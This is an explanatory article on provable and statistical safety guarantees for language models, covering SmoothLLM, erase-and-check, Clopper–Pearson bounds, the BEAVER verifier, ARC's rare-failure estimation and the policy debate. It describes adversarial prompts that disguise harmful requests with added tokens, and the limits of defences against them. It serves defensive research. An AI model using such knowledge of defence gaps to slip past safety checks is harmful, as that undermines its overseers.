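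The program must estimate $p$ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the radius is $3.8\sigma$. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that a certificate takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models, and studies how much radius and accuracy remain with fewer samples. The certificate also covers only the vote over noisy copies, so running the original classifier once gives no guarantee.

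Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, which are items in a list. A defence called SmoothLLM changes random characters of the prompt instead and takes a majority vote over $N$ altered copies. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives no harmful answer to one altered copy. According to the formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the defence then succeeds with probability

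$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% for $\alpha = 0.8$ and 83% for $\alpha = 0.6$, but only 37% for $\alpha = 0.4$.

The certificate derives $\alpha$ by assuming that an adversarial text always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline exponentially with the number of changed characters instead of dropping to zero. It assumes instead that the text then fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and estimates the decline from data on known attacks. The resulting numbers are more believable, but a new attack may not follow the same pattern. Nobody has proved either assumption for the model in question.

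### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids such a premise by checking prompts before they reach the model. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a separate filter that labels texts as harmful or safe. The procedure applies the filter to the prompt and to every version with up to $d$ tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

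To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a request $P$, and someone disguises it by adding at most $d$ tokens. One of the erased versions is then $P$ itself, so the procedure rejects the disguised prompt too. The proof doesn't depend on how the added tokens were chosen or how the filter works.

The amount of computation required depends on where the extra tokens may go. The table assumes $d = 20$ and a prompt of 100 tokens, including the extra ones.

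| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | about $7\times10^{20}$ |

Kumar and colleagues tested the filter on a standard collection of harmful requests. It detected 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier they fine-tuned on requests from the same collection. These are also the certified detection rates for any additions that $d$ is large enough to cover. With additions at the end and $d = 20$, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Erasing more tokens gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless fragment by mistake, and no theorem limits how often this happens.

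The guarantee applies only if the filter recognizes the original request without any additions. It doesn't cover reworded requests or what the language model would answer. Still, if one of the texts to check leaves out the free tokens, the filter's verdict on that text can't depend on them. This independence is easy to prove for the procedure but has been hard to prove inside a deep transformer.

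### Counting failures

A statistical certificate bounds how often a model fails on prompts from a stated distribution. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently, runs the model on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\% .$$

So the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends the calculation to any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and would give an upper bound of 0.12% here.

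Even with its failure rate limited to 0.1%, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could fail 100,000 times a day. That limit applies to real use only if real prompts follow the tested distribution.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

For a fixed prompt, a verifier can do better than sampling, because multiplying the model's probabilities for an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability $P$ that the model's answer has a given property, such as containing no email address from a list of leaked ones.

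BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved one. If the answer is complete, a separate checker decides whether it has the property. If not, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. At any time,

$$\text{probability of answers that passed} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{probability of answers that failed}.$$

For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and some other token with probability 0.1. After A the model stops with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.5. If the answer "A" passes and "B" fails, three runs of the model show that $P$ is between 0.54 and 0.85. The remaining 0.31 is the total probability of the answers that the verifier hasn't explored.

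Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that builds such a tree can resolve all partial answers above a given probability in fewer runs. At most 1,000 partial answers of any one length can have a probability above 0.001, so resolving them for answers up to 32 tokens long takes at most 32,000 runs. In the experiments, 2,500 runs were enough for most prompts.

The experiments in the paper's 2026 revision cover five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task has 300 prompts, which put ordinary benchmark requests into contexts designed to provoke violations. Answers have at most 32 tokens. A prompt is risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, safe if BEAVER proves that it is at most 10%, and open if BEAVER proves neither.

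| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a verifier that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the runs. On the code task, it proved only 1.2 times as many risky.

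These bounds hold for the real weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than any model a white-box verifier has handled. But each bound covers a single prompt at temperature 1 and relies on the checker's definition of a violation, which for toxicity is a score of at least 0.5 from another neural network.

Long answers are a more basic obstacle. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token answer has a probability of 3%, and a 500-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. The verifier would have to explore an enormous number of long answers to account for much of the total probability, unless violations show up within the first few tokens. For two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the long chain of reasoning and computed bounds only for the short answer that followed. Of the chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22%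 for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also searches a tree of answers, but adds up the probabilities of only the harmful ones. It guides the search with a direction in the residual stream that it associates with harmful text. A badly chosen direction would slow the search but could not invalidate the bound. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the proved lower bounds on the probability of harm were at most about one in a million, while the upper limits from sampling were between 4% and 28%, so the true probabilities could be anywhere in between.

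Wadhwa and colleagues also combine their bounds with a Clopper–Pearson interval. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger distribution, so the number of risky prompts gives a bound for the whole distribution. At 95% confidence, at least 46% of the contexts in the code task are risky for Llama-3.3-70B, and at least 27% are for each of the other models. An upper bound must also count the open prompts as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the two bounds together put the share of risky contexts between about 14% and 58%.

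### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately with a few million runs and multiply the estimates.

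ARC looks for algorithms that find such structure in the weights and calculate with it. It calls these algorithms *mechanistic* but hasn't formally defined the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple calculation from the weights gives an estimated average output of 0, but a hundred tested inputs, out of $2^n$, all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as $100/2^n$ unless it found a reason in the weights for the other inputs to behave the same way. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable description of a network's structure, mechanistic algorithms can always do at least as well as sampling.

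The clearest success so far is for feed-forward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through the network. In a wide layer, the input to each unit is a sum of many small terms, so it is close to normally distributed. If that input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of a ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The algorithm carries means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order statistics that correct for departures from the normal distribution.

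At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the versions that track the most statistics do worse than sampling. Depth is a problem here too, though a wider network would help.

The method does particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output exceeds a threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, the typical error was under 30%, whereas an estimate from that many samples would almost always be zero.

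None of these estimates is a certificate. The theorem behind them bounds only the average error over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network can be far off with nothing to indicate it. Training also gives the weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier work on rare outputs, reports that methods using a model's internals also beat naive sampling on that problem, but the team has since moved to simpler networks.

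In June 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first full round raised the number of layers from 8 to 32. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than sampling on 50 public networks. The entry runs each network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs, so it's unclear whether it would count as mechanistic. jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026) notes that results on held-out networks were still pending on 18 August.

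For trained models, ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears in the weights. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers writes that the team doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that he or she would regard continued failure as a serious warning sign. ARC also hasn't yet extended the estimates to transformers.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

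Some researchers want guarantees to be a condition for building powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, as operators of critical infrastructure do. In this proposal, a mathematical model describes how the system affects the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within that model.

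In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, like the ban on selling drugs without them. As evidence that proofs are possible, he describes a program that works out which algorithm a small trained network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Such a proof is about the new code, so the guarantee applies only if that code replaces the network.

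Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide for the real world. Even with complete rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about proposals that involve biology. Its speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software could compete with generally capable AI.

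A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts most of its details but not its conclusion. The commenter argues that formal methods will matter more as adversaries become more powerful, and that AI systems will get much better at mathematics. The second prediction looks likely in 2026, since GPT-5.6 Sol has derived theorems about attention that Lean could check. But a system that is better at mathematics can't prove a false property, and it would still need a precise statement of what to prove.

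Dickson's objection applies to any claim that a model will do no harm, but not to a theorem about overwhelming, where the weights and possible inputs are completely known. According to the ARC overview, no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and the guarantees for full-size models all replace "harmful" with something a program can check, such as a filter's output or a list of forbidden strings.

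A legal requirement might not need proofs. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, which give confidence intervals for a population of patients. Wadhwa and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A model's documentation would state a certified rate of risky prompts for a named checker and distribution, and anyone with the weights could recompute the rate. Developers could do this now for short answers. But unlike patients, who don't look for the conditions under which a drug fails, some users of a language model will search for prompts outside the certified distribution.
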